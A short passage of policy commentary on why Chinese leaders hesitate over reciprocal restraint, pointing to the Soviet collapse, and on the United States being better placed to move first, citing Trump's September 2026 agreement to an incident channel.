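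Chinese leaders have another reason to hesitate, because Gorbachev's reforms ended with the collapse of his party and country. Xi has treated the Soviet collapse as a warning since he took power. The United States is in a better position to take the first step, since a state that is ahead can give up part of its lead without falling behind. But when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
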